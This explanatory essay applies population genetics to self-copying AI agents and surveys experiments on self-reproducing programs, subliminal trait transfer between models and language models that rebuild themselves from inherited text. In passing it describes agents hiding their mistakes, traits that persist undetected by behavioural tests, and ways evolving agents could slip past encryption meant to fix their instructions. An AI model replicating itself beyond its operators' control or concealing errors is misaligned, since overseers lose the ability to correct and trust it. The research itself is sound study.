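Suppose one copy in 100,000 gains a trait worth a 1% advantage. Such a mutant appears every ten generations on average among 10,000 reproducers, and one in fifty survives, so the average wait for a successful one is about 500 generations. The average wait is about 44,000 generations among 100 reproducers and about 92,000 among ten. The actual wait can be far from the average. With 10,000 reproducers, there is a 37% chance that no successful mutant has appeared after 500 generations and a 5% chance that none has appeared after 1,500.

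A neutral change, one with no effect on fitness, takes over equally often in a population of any size. A population ten times as large produces ten times as many mutants, but each is a tenth as likely to take over. With the same $\mu$, a neutral change takes over about once every 100,000 generations, and ten reproducers acquire the useful trait hardly any sooner than a useless one.

Small populations also accumulate harmful changes. Suppose changes that reduce reproductive success by 1% are a hundred times as common as changes that raise it by 1%. In a population of ten, more than 80 harmful changes would spread to every member for each useful one that did. In a population of 10,000, essentially no harmful changes would.

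McCandlish and Stoltzfus point out that the calculation assumes evolution has to wait for new variants. The founders of population genetics mostly thought that selection worked on existing variation. A fleet whose users have written thousands of different sets of instructions may already have enough variation for sorting to start at once. The method also applies to new variants that arise by means other than copying errors, such as migration or infection. For agents, $\mu$ could be the rate at which they pick up a new tool from outside the fleet.

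### Traits that travel together

The waiting-time formula assumes that each variant spreads or disappears independently, but an agent that copies all its files and notes passes on all its variants together. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, so a useful gene can spread without the genes it first appeared with, whereas each lineage in an asexual population succeeds or fails as a whole. *The Influence of Deleterious Mutations on Adaptation in Asexual Populations* models this by multiplying the effects of all the mutations an individual carries.

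Suppose one agent discovers how to rent servers more cheaply, which raises its fitness by 3%. It also sends its customers needless reminders, which lowers its fitness by 2%. Its overall fitness is 1.03 × 0.98, or about 1.009 times that of its competitors. If its lineage takes over, every agent in the fleet will send needless reminders, even though the habit loses business for all of them.

A neutral trait can spread alongside a useful one, which biologists call *hitchhiking*. If the agent that discovers cheap servers also hides its mistakes, all its descendants may hide theirs. Drift alone would take about 20,000 generations to spread a neutral trait from one agent to an entire population of 10,000, but a sweep can do it far sooner. But hitchhiking doesn't favour hiding mistakes over admitting them. If 10% of the agents hide their mistakes, and every agent is equally likely to make the next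 big discovery, there is a 10% chance that the discoverer hides its mistakes, which is also the chance that the habit would take over by drift. An observer who saw the habit spread this quickly could easily conclude, wrongly, that it helped agents reproduce.

Good variants can also slow or stop each other's spread. While the lineage with the 3% advantage is still spreading, an agent in another lineage might find a better way to bill customers that gives it a 5% advantage. Neither lineage can get the other's discovery by copying itself. The first grows as long as its fitness is above average, but the second raises the average as it spreads, so the first eventually starts to shrink. The cheaper servers then vanish from the population unless an agent in the winning lineage rediscovers them. According to *The effects of linkage on comparative estimators of selection*, this process, called *clonal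 interference*, is rare when few useful mutations arise, because one sweep usually finishes before the next begins.

In the earlier example with 10,000 reproducers, successful mutants arrive about every 500 generations, but a variant with a 1% advantage takes more than 900 generations to spread from 1% of the population to 99%, so sweeps would already overlap. With a million reproducers, the formula gives a wait of five generations, but most of those mutants would compete with one another, so the population would not adapt a hundred times as fast as one of 10,000.

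Agents can partly escape these constraints by exchanging components. If an agent sends its billing routine to an agent in another lineage, the recipient's copies can inherit that routine along with the recipient's own discovery. The more freely agents share tools and notes, the less a trait's success depends on the lineage where it first appeared.

### Programs that copy themselves

In *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, LaBar and Adami (2016) tested whether large or small populations evolve more complex programs. They used Avida, a software system in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. Each new program replaces a randomly chosen one, which produces drift.

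LaBar and Adami ran 100 populations at each of four main sizes, from 10 to 10,000 programs, for 250,000 generations. Each population started from a program of 15 instructions, barely more than it needed to copy itself. Each instruction had a 1% chance of a copying error, and occasionally a copy gained or lost an instruction. Programs that could perform any of nine logic operations received extra processor time and so reproduced faster.

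The populations of ten evolved a median of four logic operations, those of 100 a median of zero, and those of 1,000 and 10,000 a median of one. The smallest and largest populations both ended with programs of about 35 instructions, but for different reasons. In programs this short, about 80% of insertions were lethal, and the rest typically cut fitness by 10% to 90%. By Kimura's formula, an insertion that lowers fitness by 20% has nearly a 1% chance of taking over a population of ten and practically no chance in a population of 100. Harmful insertions therefore spread in the smallest populations, and later mutations could make the extra instructions useful. The largest populations produced so many mutants that some had the rare insertions that helped immediately.

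Small populations were also more likely to die out. Of the 100 populations of ten programs, 47 went extinct, compared with one of the 100 populations of twenty and none of the populations of thirty or more. These populations died out because their long programs had collected so many harmful mutations that their offspring could no longer reproduce. LaBar and Adami left the extinct populations out of their statistics, so the median of four operations covers only the 53 populations of ten that survived.

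The advantage of small populations also depended on the mix of copying errors. When the experimenters made deletions nine times as common as insertions, only one population of ten died out, but the small populations lost their advantage, and only the largest evolved a median above zero. The ancestor's tiny size probably mattered too. LaBar and Adami expect large populations to evolve faster if the ancestor already has plenty of spare code. Agents built on language models, which start with enormous numbers of weights and can carry long instructions, seem closer to that case.

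A second experiment tested whether small populations can keep their fitness gains. In *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, LaBar and Adami (2017) evolved 100 populations of 100 programs and 100 populations of 10,000 for 100,000 generations. Median fitness reached 1.85 times the ancestor's in the small populations and 2.05 times in the large ones. Small populations might lag because fewer useful mutants appear in them or because they lose their gains. When LaBar and Adami repeated the small-population runs but prevented harmful mutations, fitness rose to 2.05 times the ancestor's, so most of the gap had come from lost gains.

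The small populations had adapted differently, evolving programs in which most changes were either harmless or so harmful that selection removed them even in a small population. In their most common programs, 11% of all possible single changes would have lowered fitness by less than 5%, compared with 31% in the programs from large populations. Drift can spread harmful changes of this size. LaBar and Adami then put each program into ten new populations of only 50 and ran them for another 1,000 generations. Fitness fell by a median of 1% in programs from small populations and 6% in those from large ones.

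The paper's mathematical model puts a number on this trade-off. A population can reach a high level of fitness through $n$ small improvements, or a level lower by $\epsilon$ through one large improvement that drift is unlikely to undo. It tends to end up at the lower, sturdier level when its size is below

$$N_{\text{crit}} = 1 + (n-1)\,\frac{\ln(1/\kappa)}{2\epsilon}$$

where $\kappa$ is the rate of useful mutations divided by their average benefit. With two small improvements, a $\kappa$ of 0.01 and a 1% difference in fitness, the critical size is about 231. It roughly triples for four small improvements, because there are more small gains to lose.

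### Neural networks in small and large worlds

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard-led study, uses agents far more complex than Avida's programs. Each agent has its own neural network, with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights, and lives on a grid where it must collect water, energy and a material called biomass. An agent with enough resources can copy itself, and the simulator adds random noise to the copy's weights. The agents have no goal or reward and do not learn during their lives, so behaviour changes only through mutation and reproduction.

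In the main experiment, agents that wandered onto dry land often died there and left their biomass behind. Agents that could walk inland, collect it and find their way back to the water had plenty of food. Bejjani and colleagues called this behaviour mining and counted it as present once the biomass on land fell by at least 10% from its peak. They ran four trials at each of five world sizes, with a starting population proportional to the area. The agents in these runs could sense compass directions.

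| Starting agents | Trials with mining | Trials ending in extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

When agents had no compass to sense direction, mining appeared in only one of 20 trials, in the largest world. A larger population did little to make up for the missing compass.

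Four trials per size is a small sample, so Bejjani and colleagues ran 192 more in worlds that started with 512 or 8,192 agents. At any given moment, populations in the smaller worlds were about 25 times as likely to die out, and those in the larger worlds were about six times as likely to start mining. The waiting-time formula also favors larger worlds for mining, but it alone would predict a factor of 16, since they started with 16 times as many agents. The observed factor could be smaller because successful mutants take longer to spread across a larger world, or because they must clear far more biomass to cause the 10% drop.

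The size of the starting population made no difference by itself. In worlds of the same area, mining appeared as often with 128 starting agents as with 8,192, because within the first 50,000 steps every population settled near the number that the food could support. When the experimenters varied the food supply, worlds with more food supported larger populations, which evolved mining more reliably and went extinct less often. For AI agents, the comparable number would be how many the available computing power and income can sustain, rather than how many an operator initially launches.

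Bejjani and colleagues also divided the same total of 32,768 starting agents in three ways. Mining appeared in all four worlds of 8,192 agents and in 15 of 16 worlds of 2,048, but only unreliably in the 64 worlds of 512, many of which died out. They take this as evidence that a large world is more than a collection of small ones. The success rates alone don't establish that, because sixteen unconnected small worlds would also be more likely than one to contain at least one mining population. The extinctions are better evidence. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, explains in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), an account from Harvard's Kempner Institute, that a larger population is more likely to survive early accidents and so has more time for useful behaviour to take hold. Kimura's formula leaves out this benefit because it assumes that the population never dies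 out.

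## How faithfully must a trait be inherited?

Even in a large population, a trait that gives a strong advantage will not spread by natural selection unless offspring inherit it. *Heritability*, which describes how well differences among parents predict differences among their offspring, is easy to confuse with *copying fidelity*, the probability that an offspring keeps its parent's version of a trait. A population can have perfect copying fidelity and zero heritability, for example when every parent has the same version of the trait.

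### The breeder's equation

When each offspring has a single parent, heritability is the slope of the straight line that best fits a plot of offspring trait values against parent trait values. If a parent is ten points above the population mean, its offspring will also average ten points above the mean when the slope is one, but will average no higher than the mean when the slope is zero.

Call the slope $h^2$ (the square is a convention, and $h^2$ is the heritability itself). A parent with trait value $z$ then has offspring that average $\bar{z} + h^2(z-\bar{z})$. Weighting each parent by its number of offspring gives the mean of the next generation, which differs from the old mean by

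$$R = h^2 S$$

Here $R$ is the response to selection, the change in the mean from one generation to the next. $S$ is the selection differential, the mean of the parents, weighted by number of offspring, minus the mean of their whole generation. $S$ equals the selection term of the Price equation. For the four agents that kept half of each deviation, $S$ was 3.75 points and the slope was 0.5, which gives the same rise of 1.875 points as before. *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* (Houchmandzadeh, 2013) calls this *breeder's equation* a cornerstone of the genetics of traits that vary by degree.

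The equation can also be used to estimate heritability from measured values of $S$ and $R$. Suppose the agents in a fleet complete an average of 40 jobs a day each, and the operator copies only the best performers, which average 50. If the next generation averages 42, then $S$ is 10, $R$ is 2 and the heritability is 0.2. Four fifths of the chosen agents' lead came from things their copies did not inherit, such as easy jobs or a fast server.

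*The ‘algebra of evolution’*, a study of body mass in wild birds, warns that the equation assumes the trait itself causes the difference in fitness, or that the calculation includes every related trait that does. That may be reasonable when a breeder picks animals by the trait, but it is much less safe in nature. For example, agents on well-funded accounts might both write longer reports and start more copies, because they can afford to. $S$ for report length would be positive, and some of the variation in length might be heritable. But if the inherited part makes no difference to reproduction, reports will not get longer, even though the equation predicts that they will.

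### Perfect copies with nothing to select

*Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance* defines heritability as the genetic variance of a trait divided by its total variance. Among the members of a clone, the genetic variance is zero, so heritability is zero however much they differ in the trait.

At the start of the twentieth century, the Danish biologist Wilhelm Johannsen experimented with beans that fertilised themselves, so each line was almost genetically uniform. Individual beans within a line still differed in weight. According to *We still fail to account for Mendel's observations*, these experiments led him to distinguish an organism's genotype from its phenotype, the traits it shows. Variation within such a pure line comes from the environment, so *Digitalizing breeding in plants* calls selection within it meaningless.

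Instances of one unmodified model are a pure line too, even if some earn more because their prompts or tasks differ. Their copying fidelity is one, but heritability is zero, and so is the response to selection. If each copy also received its parent's prompt, differences between prompts would become heritable, and selection could act on them.

Heritability describes a population, so it can change even when copying accuracy doesn't. Suppose luck alone gives the agents' spending a standard deviation of five points. If inherited differences also have a standard deviation of five points, heritability is 25/(25 + 25), or 0.5. If a selective sweep reduces the inherited standard deviation to one point, heritability drops to 1/26, or about 0.04.

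### How quickly inherited differences fade

When copies drift back towards a default, a lineage loses a share of its deviation from that default each generation, as in the version of the four-agent example where copies keep half of the deviation. After ten generations, 35% of the deviation remains if the parent–offspring slope is 0.9, and 0.1% remains if it is 0.5.

This limits how far selection can move a trait, even if it never lets up. Let $D$ be the population's distance from the default and $b$ the slope. Each generation, selection adds $S$ and copying then keeps a fraction $b$ of the total, so the population stops moving when $D = b(D+S)$, or

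$$D = \frac{b}{1-b}\,S$$

At a slope of 0.5, the limit is one generation's worth of selection, and at 0.9 it is nine generations' worth. Yudkowsky's estimate that corporations can accumulate about four generations' worth would correspond to a slope of 0.8.

A slope of 0.5 between parents and offspring can also occur when nothing inherited fades. This happens if agents copy their notes exactly and half of the variation in performance comes from fresh luck in each generation. The offspring then lose only the part of their parents' deviation that came from luck, and their own descendants keep the rest indefinitely. The slope between grandparents and grandchildren distinguishes the two cases, because it is 0.25 if copying loses half of the deviation each time and 0.5 if only luck was lost.

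### The error threshold

Some traits do not fade by degrees, because a copy either keeps them or loses them. Let the carriers of a favoured trait have fitness $1+s$, compared with 1 for everyone else, and let $q$ be the trait's copying fidelity. Copies that lose the trait become ordinary agents, and ordinary agents never regain it. If the carriers' share is now $p$, the average fitness is $1+sp$, and the carriers' share in the next generation is

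$$p' = \frac{p\,(1+s)\,q}{1+sp}$$

While carriers are rare, the denominator is close to one, so they increase only if

$$(1+s)\,q > 1$$

The point where this product equals one is the *error threshold*. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) derives it from a similar model with two genotypes. The fitter genotype survives only if its fitness times its error-free fraction exceeds the same product for its rival.

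With a 10% advantage, more than 91% of copies must keep the trait. Above the threshold, the carriers settle at the share where $p'$ equals $p$:

$$p^* = \frac{(1+s)\,q-1}{s}$$

At 95% fidelity, a trait with a 10% advantage settles at 45% of the population, so most agents lack it even though selection favours it. A trait with a 5% advantage disappears, because 1.05 × 0.95 is 0.9975, which is less than 1. It disappears slowly, since the carriers' share halves only about every 277 generations once they are rare.

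| Advantage | Fidelity at the threshold | Final share at 99% fidelity | Final share at 95% fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 98% | 90% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 89% | 45% |
| 5% | 95.2% | 79% | 0 |
| 1% | 99.01% | 0 | 0 |

Complex traits need far more accurate copying than simple ones. If a trait has $L$ parts and each has a probability $u$ of being miscopied, the whole trait is copied intact with probability $(1-u)^L$. If the trait gives a 10% reproductive advantage and copying makes one error per thousand parts, selection can maintain at most 95 parts. With the same advantage and DNA's rate of about one error per hundred million bases, the limit is around 9.5 million bases. The chemist Manfred Eigen presented this threshold in 1971 as a limit on how much information a genome can store (Wilke, 2005, *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*). An agent that rewrites its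 notes for every copy might reliably pass on a single useful habit but garble a 200-step procedure. At one error per thousand steps, the procedure would need to give an advantage of more than 22% for selection to maintain it.

The threshold is much less sharp when lost traits can reappear. If 1% of ordinary agents' copies independently acquire the trait with a 5% advantage and 95% fidelity, perhaps because many users write similar instructions, the trait settles at about 34% of the population instead of disappearing. Without selection, the same rates of copying errors and rediscovery would keep it at 17%.

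Errors that only break copies have a different effect. If 5% of all copies crash regardless of parent, the favoured variant and its competitors lose the same fraction, so the variant still spreads. Wilke cites a mathematical proof that no error threshold exists when some genotypes are lethal, and he complains that most theoretical work assumes that no genotypes are lethal. The claim that lethal genotypes rule out a threshold is too strong as a general rule, because the model of Bull and colleagues has a threshold even though some of its mutants die. The threshold arises because the fitter genotype can lose a much larger fraction of its offspring to errors than its rival does.

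A variant that better withstands copying errors can therefore beat a fitter one, an effect known as *survival of the flattest*. Suppose an elaborate set of instructions gives agents 20% more offspring, but only 80% of the copies still work. A plain set gives 5% more offspring, and 98% of its copies still work. Multiplying relative offspring by the share of working copies gives 0.96 for the elaborate set and 1.03 for the plain one, so the plain set wins.

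### Muller's ratchet and mutational meltdown

Crossing the error threshold replaces one variant with another, but it doesn't necessarily shrink the population. Extinction is a separate danger, and small asexual populations can die out after losing their fittest members by chance.

Suppose each new copy picks up $U$ harmful errors on average and each error reduces fitness by a fraction $c$. In a large population, the number of errors per agent follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of rare, independent events, with mean $\theta$. Selection lowers the mean to $\theta(1-c)$, and copying then adds $U$. The mean stops changing when $\theta = U/c$, at which point the share of agents with no errors is $e^{-U/c}$.

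If copying introduces one error per ten copies and each error reduces an agent's reproduction by 2%, agents carry five errors on average and 0.67% carry none. That is 67 agents in a population of 10,000, about seven in a population of 1,000 and usually none in a population of 100. If the few error-free agents leave no offspring by chance, agents with one error become the best available, and chance can then eliminate those too. Each loss is a "click" of *Muller's ratchet*, named after the geneticist Hermann Muller. The loss is permanent if errors never reverse and, as *Distribution of the Fittest Individuals and the Rate of Muller's Ratchet* explains, lineages cannot recombine to rebuild an error-free genome. *Muller's Ratchet and compensatory mutation in Caenorhabditis briggsae mitochondrial genome evolution* cites laboratory experiments that detected the ratchet's effects in RNA molecules,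 viruses, bacteria and yeast.

The ratchet can lead to *mutational meltdown*. As harmful errors accumulate, fitness falls and the population shrinks. Drift then becomes stronger, so more harmful errors spread and the population shrinks further. LaBar and Adami's tiny Avida populations died out under a load of harmful mutations in much this way. A shrinking population also produces fewer useful mutants. *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations* calls this "mutational drought" and considers it the bigger cause of such declines.

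An operator with a clean master file or an agent with access to a backup can restore the error-free version at any time, which bacteria cannot do. Agents that exchange components can also replace a damaged tool with an intact one from another lineage. The ratchet therefore matters most for small groups of agents that have lost their originals and copy only from one another.

### When copying is too exact

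At the other extreme, exact copying prevents harmful errors but also stops new variants from arising. By the waiting-time formula in the previous section, halving the rate of useful changes doubles the wait for the next successful one.

Selection often favors more accurate copying. When harmful errors and selection balance, average fitness is roughly $e^{-U}$ of what it would be without errors, where $U$ is the average number of harmful errors per copy. This is a standard result that Wilke also gives. How harmful each error is doesn't affect the average, because selection removes more harmful errors sooner. A lineage that makes five harmful errors per hundred copies therefore ends up about 5% fitter than one that makes ten. In an asexual population, accurate copying can spread because it stays with the lineage that benefits from it.

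The fitness gained from more accurate copying shrinks as copying improves. Halving an error rate of one per thousand copies raises fitness by only 0.05%, so selection for the improvement outweighs drift only when the effective population size is well above 2,000. Greater accuracy may also require more time or computing power. In a changing environment, a lineage with a higher error rate may acquire a useful change first, and the higher error rate can then spread along with that change.

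Agents that copy their files exactly are already at this extreme until someone edits or retrains a file.

Designers could encrypt a nanodevice's copying instructions to prevent heritable variation, since an error in them would then produce a dead device instead of a slightly different one. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky adds that each nanodevice would build its offspring from an exact copy of the original instructions, so faults in its own body would not reach later generations.

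Yudkowsky saw one way a fault could be inherited even if the instructions never changed. A robot arm that fails to place one atom might build another arm with the same fault. He called such errors "prions", after the misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold, and doubted that they would affect reproduction much. One commenter was more worried about evolution in the nanodevices' software.

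The gap would be much wider for AI agents. Encrypting only the weights would leave an agent's notes, instructions and tools open to change, and those can strongly affect how many customers it wins and how many copies it starts. The encryption would have to cover everything a copy receives, and agents must not hold the key, because an agent that can decrypt, edit and re-encrypt its own instructions can produce working variants. Even complete encryption would not stop sorting among existing versions. If a fleet starts with two encrypted versions and one reproduces faster, that version can take over because each copy preserves it exactly.

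### What researchers have measured in AI models

To measure heritability among AI agents, a researcher would need many parents that differ in a trait and several offspring from each, all working under comparable conditions. The researcher could then calculate the slope of offspring trait values against parent trait values. Existing studies measure other kinds of resemblance.

The largest study, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a public repository where developers share models and fine-tune each other's. It treated each model's metadata, such as its licence, languages and intended task, as its DNA, and compared the wording between related models. Models in the same family were more alike than random pairs, but models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like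 the parent.

This result means that siblings tend to change in the same direction. Random copying errors would make siblings differ more from each other than from the parent, because the difference between two siblings would include both sets of changes. Developers often narrow a multilingual model to English, for instance, and write documentation about half as long as the parent's. In the Price equation, this consistent shift belongs to the transmission term, and it occurs whether or not the altered models attract more offspring.

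The licence differed from the parent's in 15% of about 320,000 cases and the task differed in 23%, so copying fidelity was 85% for licences and 77% for tasks. If these rates held for ten generations and no change was reversed, 20% of lineages would keep the original licence and 7% the original task. To persist despite these losses, a licence would need a reproductive advantage of about 18% and a task about 30%.

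These results don't measure heritability in the technical sense, because Laufer and colleagues compared descriptions of models rather than weights or behaviour, and did not estimate a slope. Relatives may also resemble each other because the same developers or software templates wrote their descriptions. Changes in the labels can also exaggerate changes in the models. *Inherited Weights* (2026) points out that a fine-tuned model keeps most of its base model's knowledge and cultural assumptions, and remains subject to the base model's licence, whatever the new label says.

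Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) tested whether one model can inherit another's behaviour. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat, although it has never seen the teacher's instructions. Cloud and colleagues call this *subliminal learning*, and in their experiments it occurred only when teacher and student started from the same base model or closely matched ones.

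Their experiments covered one generation. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran ten in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained three copies of a model to prefer owls and started a lineage from each. Every new generation was a fresh copy of the original model, fine-tuned on filtered numbers that its predecessor had generated. The three starting models mentioned owls in every test answer. The rate fell to 56% in the first generation and 21% in the tenth, while the untreated model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The tenth generation's rate was 38% of the first's, which means the lineages kept an average of about 90% of the rate at each of the nine steps between them.

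The 90% is close to the slope of 0.9 in the earlier calculation, but it describes how one trait faded in selected lineages and is not a heritability. All three lineages began with the same preference, so there were no differences among parents to compare with differences among offspring. Vo and colleagues had also chosen two of the three starting models because most of their outputs survived the filter. Another starting model, which answered mostly in words, lost nearly all its outputs to the filter and did not pass on the preference.

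A model can also inherit a trait without showing it in its behaviour, so behavioural tests alone can miss it. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instruction that precedes each conversation, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but their internal activity was still shifted in the starting models' direction. The researchers then subtracted the original model's activity from a tenth-generation model's and added the difference to the original model. Again without the standard instruction, the original model now mentioned owls in 19% of its answers. Vo and colleagues did not test whether a model that never mentions owls can pass the preference on.

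Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is a dependable form of inheritance. They found that it disappeared when they retrained all of a student's weights, and that it occurred only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights. Even then, it depended on the add-on's size and on the wording around the question. In one set of tests, students of a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of answers under the instruction used in training, but in only 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found the effect reliable only with small add-ons but, according to Vo and colleagues, treats this as part of the mechanism rather than an artefact. Either way, how faithfully such a trait is copied depends on how the offspring are trained and questioned.

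Transmission also varies by trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used paraphrased sentences instead of numbers and found strong transmission for only two of five traits.

Students often inherit a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers 30 different preferences at a time, such as colours or animals, and measured how much training raised each student's probability of giving each possible answer. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 comparisons, another answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. Because the teachers differed, this design comes closer to a test of heritability, but it measures each student's gain over its starting point,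 not the slope of offspring traits against parent traits.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found an even looser resemblance, in which students acquired the teacher's subject without its attitude. After training on numbers alone, 53 of 56 students represented unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait. The shift was similar whether the teacher loved or hated the subject, for the two traits where this was tested. Students of a teacher that hated owls never named the owl as their favourite animal.

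Hintze measured resemblance across a wider range of abilities. A child model was trained on text from its parent and an inherited collection of texts. On the parent's own writing, the child predicted the same next word or word fragment as the parent 71% of the time, but their answers to factual questions agreed only 42% of the time. The parent answered 79 of 100 such questions correctly and the child 28. The child was more likely to answer correctly on the facts where its parent's confidence was highest. These figures measure copying fidelity for one parent and its child, and they vary too much between abilities for a single figure to describe how faithfully the model reproduced.

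## What happened when language models reproduced with errors?

Hintze compared one parent with its child as part of a larger set of experiments on whether language models can evolve by natural selection. Selection requires variation, and exact copies of a weight file have none, so he tested three other methods of reproduction, each of which introduces errors.

| Method | What offspring inherit | Where errors come from | Cost of one copy |
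|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | All the weights | No errors | Copying a file |
| Retraining | A text that describes how to build the model | The parent's mistakes in writing out the text | Training a small model |
| Mutated weights | The weights, slightly altered | Random changes during copying | Copying a file |
| Teaching | The text and part of the parent's knowledge | The parent's mistakes in writing out the text | Days on a powerful graphics card |

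Hintze tested retraining and mutated weights on models with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights, and teaching on a model with 600 million.

### A text that rebuilds its own model

A language model normally can't read its own weights, so it can't write them out for its offspring. Hintze's solution comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who saw that a self-reproducing machine needs a description of itself. The machine first follows the description to build its offspring, then copies the description into it. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) had already described neural networks that contain all the information needed to rebuild the mechanism that produces them.

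In Hintze's version, the description is a short text that is also a computer program. A supporting system that he calls the box runs the program, which builds a new model and trains it to memorise the text. The box then gives the model a fixed prompt, and the model writes the text out from memory, one character at a time. The box picks each character at random according to the model's probabilities, so a model that has memorised the text badly makes more mistakes, which serve as the mutations. The box never inspects or corrects a text. It also cuts the models off from the internet and from each other's files, so a model can't pass on its weights directly.

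The first model had about 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed its lineage for three generations and had each parent write 20 offspring texts, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The other 17 all contained fatal errors, because almost any change to computer code breaks it. He then added about a thousand characters of comments, which don't affect how a program runs. In one offspring, the word "ever" in a comment became "evs.". All 20 of its offspring inherited the error, as did all 20 offspring of one of those.

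Hintze also asked other language models to write a text of this kind. Five of nine leading models wrote a working one whose offspring also reproduced. Two of seven openly available models with 14 to 32 billion weights did so too, but none of the 18 models that he ran on local computers did. A content filter blocked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, although the same model, working as Hintze's coding assistant, had written the texts for his main experiments.

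### Two mutations in a population of 100

The first model was a poor starting point for selection because it already copied itself well and its errors were either fatal or had no effect. Hintze therefore designed a new ancestor that copied itself badly and had about 27,000 weights. Its text included 48 lines that together determined settings such as network size and learning speed. An error in one of these lines shifted a setting slightly instead of crashing the program. Only about 5.5% of the ancestor's offspring were exact copies.

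Each of the 100 models in a generation could use up to 40 trillion arithmetic operations for its own training and for producing offspring, which took one trillion each. The ancestor needed 15.6 trillion for training, which left enough for 24 offspring. The box pooled all the models' offspring and drew 100 at random for the next generation, including any that would not work.

After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations explain the improvement, and all 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both. Each mutation deleted a line break, which disabled two lines of settings. The first made the network slightly wider, and the second made it learn faster. The table shows the ancestor and the first carrier of each mutation.

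| Model | Training cost (trillion operations) | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| With the first mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| With both mutations | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation made training take more resources, which reduced the number of offspring, but it spread because far more of them worked. An ancestor with average luck leaves 1.3 exact copies. Counting only exact copies, the mutation therefore had a selection coefficient of about 8.

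Selection needed an advantage of that size in this population because only 7 to 12 of the 100 models worked in generations 1 to 3, so each next generation came from about a dozen parents at most. With an effective population size that small, a mutation with a 1% advantage would have spread or disappeared mostly by chance.

### Why rewarding speed ended in extinction

An earlier run started from the same ancestor, also with 100 models, but had no computing budget. Instead, the less computing a model used in training, the more likely the box was to choose it as a parent. One mutant had lost its settings and barely trained, so it used very little computing and was chosen in 99 of the 100 parent draws in generation 17. But it had not learned its text well enough to pass it on, so its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

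The mutant's fitness was therefore zero, but the rule rewarded speed instead, without limit. Under the budget, even a model that used none of it for training could have had only 40 offspring, compared with 25 for a good copier. In a population like the main run's final one, those 40 would have taken about two of the next generation's 100 places, and the lineage would have ended with them.

An operator who copies whichever agents finish first could make the same mistake if the fastest agents save time by neglecting the notes their copies will need.

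### What selection ignored

Hintze next followed three lineages to see what happens to the parts of a text that are not under selection. In each generation, the best of a few offspring became the only parent of the next, even if it was worse than its own parent.

The first two lineages competed on how accurately they copied and how little computing they used. Their score was $A^2/C$, where $A$ is the share of offspring that work and $C$ is the amount of computing needed to make a copy. Squaring $A$ makes the score proportional to the number of working grandchildren per unit of computing, since both the children and their own offspring have to work.

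One of these lineages carried an abridged short story that had no effect on its score. The computation needed to make a copy fell from 60 trillion operations to 2.6 billion, a factor of more than 20,000. Along the way, the model lost its attention layer, which lets a language model relate different parts of a text, but it could still reproduce by storing which character belonged at which position. The story lost its title and became garbled, and deletions shortened it from 2,141 characters to 1,282, so later copies needed less computation.

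The other lineage carried 100 questions with answers, and its ancestor answered all of them correctly. After 300 generations, 26 of the lines contained errors and the model answered 84 questions correctly. No useful mutation appeared in this lineage.

The third lineage competed at a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. A gap between the player's sensors makes the two look alike at a glance, so a perfect player has to remember what it saw earlier. The strategy was a line of 64 letters in the inherited text, one for each combination of what the player senses and remembers. The ancestor handled 47.5% of blocks correctly. After eight generations, the lineage passed 77.5%, the best possible score without memory, and after 107 it played perfectly. This took 1.25 hours on one graphics card.

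The language model itself contributed little to this success, since an ordinary program that mutated and selected the same 64 letters improved about as fast. Hintze had also trained the model to regularly miscopy about four of the 64 letters while copying most of the remaining text exactly. New strategies therefore appeared all the time, and few came with a broken copying program.

Selection in this lineage depended only on the game, so the copying process also deteriorated. A mutation in generation 2 doubled the resources needed to make a copy, and another in generation 97 left the model unable to write three of the twelve letters that strategies could use.

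Each generation in these lineages had only one parent, so the effective population size was one for any trait that didn't affect the score. Even a larger population wouldn't have preserved a story that didn't affect reproduction.

### When the weights themselves mutate

Retraining every offspring takes a lot of computation, so Hintze also tried passing on the weights directly. Each model had 10,761 weights and could write a program that copied them with a few random changes. The offspring inherited the altered weights and wrote its own program, which might differ from its parent's. The same program also contained a strategy for the block game, which was tested over 80 trials. Each additional correct trial raised the model's fitness by 20%.

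Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The ancestor handled 50% of the trials correctly.

| Chance that a weight changes | Average changes per copy | Average final accuracy | Best population | Populations that died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 57% | 65% | 75 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 0.32 | 59% | 73% | 12 |
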